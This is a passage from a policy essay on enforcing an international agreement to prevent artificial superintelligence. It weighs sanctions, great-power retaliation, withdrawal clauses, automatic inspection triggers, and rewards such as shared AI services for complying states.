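Fixing penalties in advance would make the threat of sanctions more credible. Trager and colleagues cite evidence that international agreements are most likely to achieve their aims when they include enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance. But the American laws of the 1970s also fixed penalties in advance, and presidents waived them when they needed Pakistan's help. A written rule makes exceptions politically harder to grant but can't prevent them.

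### Vetoes, retaliation and the fear of falling behind

Members could get around a veto in the Security Council by writing the penalties into their own trade laws. That would work reasonably well against a small state with few allies, but much less well against one with a patron willing to supply it, as Russia and China have shown with North Korea.

A great power can also retaliate. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets made from them, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop production. That October it announced much broader controls. Within about a month, it agreed to suspend the new controls for a year as part of a truce. In return, the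 United States relaxed its technology controls by suspending a rule that had extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* suggests that members impose penalties together, so that retaliation falls on all of them. The target could still single out the member least able to bear retaliation. Stockpiles and a promise to share the losses would help, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Until members had taken these steps, a threat to cut off trade with China would not be very believable.

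Members would also have commercial reasons not to enforce the sanctions. A chip seller could charge an outside state far more than the normal price, and ASML would lose a large part of its revenue if it stopped selling to China. The certification plan addresses this by making a member's access to AI markets depend on enforcing the rules. That incentive is strong while most large markets belong to the agreement, but it would become weak if two or three of them left.

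A member might also respond to an outside project by restarting its own. Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead of an outside state that had just acquired enough chips to match them. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. The shorter period deters in a way that sanctions don't, because an outside state that expects members to restart can't count on a lasting lead, which makes its project less valuable. But if members did restart, they would bring back the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

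The hardest objection to answer is that a government may believe restraint would leave it permanently inferior. For middle powers, this fear is a poor reason to build frontier AI, because an expensive project that came third or fourth would not protect them. A 2026 essay from Forethought argues that they would find it very hard to catch up with the United States, and recommends that they secure access to frontier AI and build industries that complement it, such as robots and semiconductors.

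A great power has a better reason to worry, because it might lose a race that it could have won. Suppose half of the $5 trillion that it expects from the system is the value of not falling under a rival's control. If inspections convinced its leaders that no rival was building such a system either, its expected gain would fall from $2.2 trillion to $950 billion. Members would then need about a one-in-three chance of lasting sanctions to deter it, instead of a 77 percent chance. Reliable inspections of the members are therefore part of deterring outsiders. The MIRI draft partly provides for this by letting the United States and China each run their own verification effort. But a challenge inspection needs consensus on the executive council, whose first members would be those two countries, so either could block one.

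### Designing penalties and rewards

Automatic penalties would help most against states like the oil exporter. If its largest customer stays out of the sanctions, increasing the chance of lasting sanctions from 50 to 90 percent raises the expected loss from $67.5 billion to $121.5 billion, just enough to deter it. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for inspections that start automatically when sources such as power-grid data and chip exports indicate unusual computing activity. Under earlier treaties, governments have tended not to request inspections when the suspect had a great-power patron, but with an automatic trigger nobody would have to make the accusation.

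False alarms are the main danger of an automatic response. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, which models developers' incentives, finds that larger fines deter cheating but may also discourage participation, while better detection deters cheating without that drawback. Governments would probably react similarly, especially if members faced penalties that nonmembers escaped. A sensible automatic response would therefore start with steps members could quickly reverse, such as suspending chip deliveries and access to rented computing. Trade and banking sanctions could follow if the state refused an inspection.

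The trigger also has to come early. If members wait for a finished model, sanctions can only punish a state that already has what it wanted. Members could act sooner if the trigger were a large chip order or a new data center. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would give members a clear threshold. By Finke's figures, acting when construction starts would give sanctions an extra four months to a year to work, plus the time training takes. That is still less than the 17 months taken by the quickest sanctions in the table, so the early measures would have to slow the project itself as well as hurt the economy.

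A state also needs to believe that the sanctions will end if it stops. The MIRI draft requires any country that uses force to state publicly what would make it end that use of force, but its call for sanctions has no such requirement. It should, because Iraq's and Iran's experience badly damaged belief in sanctions relief. Members could publish the conditions for lifting sanctions in advance, such as placing the chips under inspection and halting the training run, and let the penalties lapse unless a majority voted to renew them. Access to computing would be a good first reward, because a provider can restore it within days, much faster than banks tend to return, and withdraw it again if the state resumes its project.

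Countries that comply from the start also need a reason to do so. In the first example, suppose that no chip embargo existed but the members gave the small economy AI services worth $6 billion a year while it complied. Losing these services would raise its yearly loss from $10 billion to $16 billion and its expected loss to $51 billion, slightly more than its expected gain. Carnegie Endowment researchers have recommended using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries, and warned that overly strict controls would cause American companies to lose foreign markets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised its members help with civilian nuclear power.

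A country might not trust the promise of benefits, because members could raise their prices or attach new demands once it has given up its chance to build frontier AI. *Treaty-Following AI* lists continuing to enforce benefit-sharing promises as one of the difficulties such agreements would face. Long-term contracts with several competing providers would offer the country some protection. Jointly inspected data centers on its own soil would also help, but they would leave it with more chips to seize if it later decided to defy the agreement.
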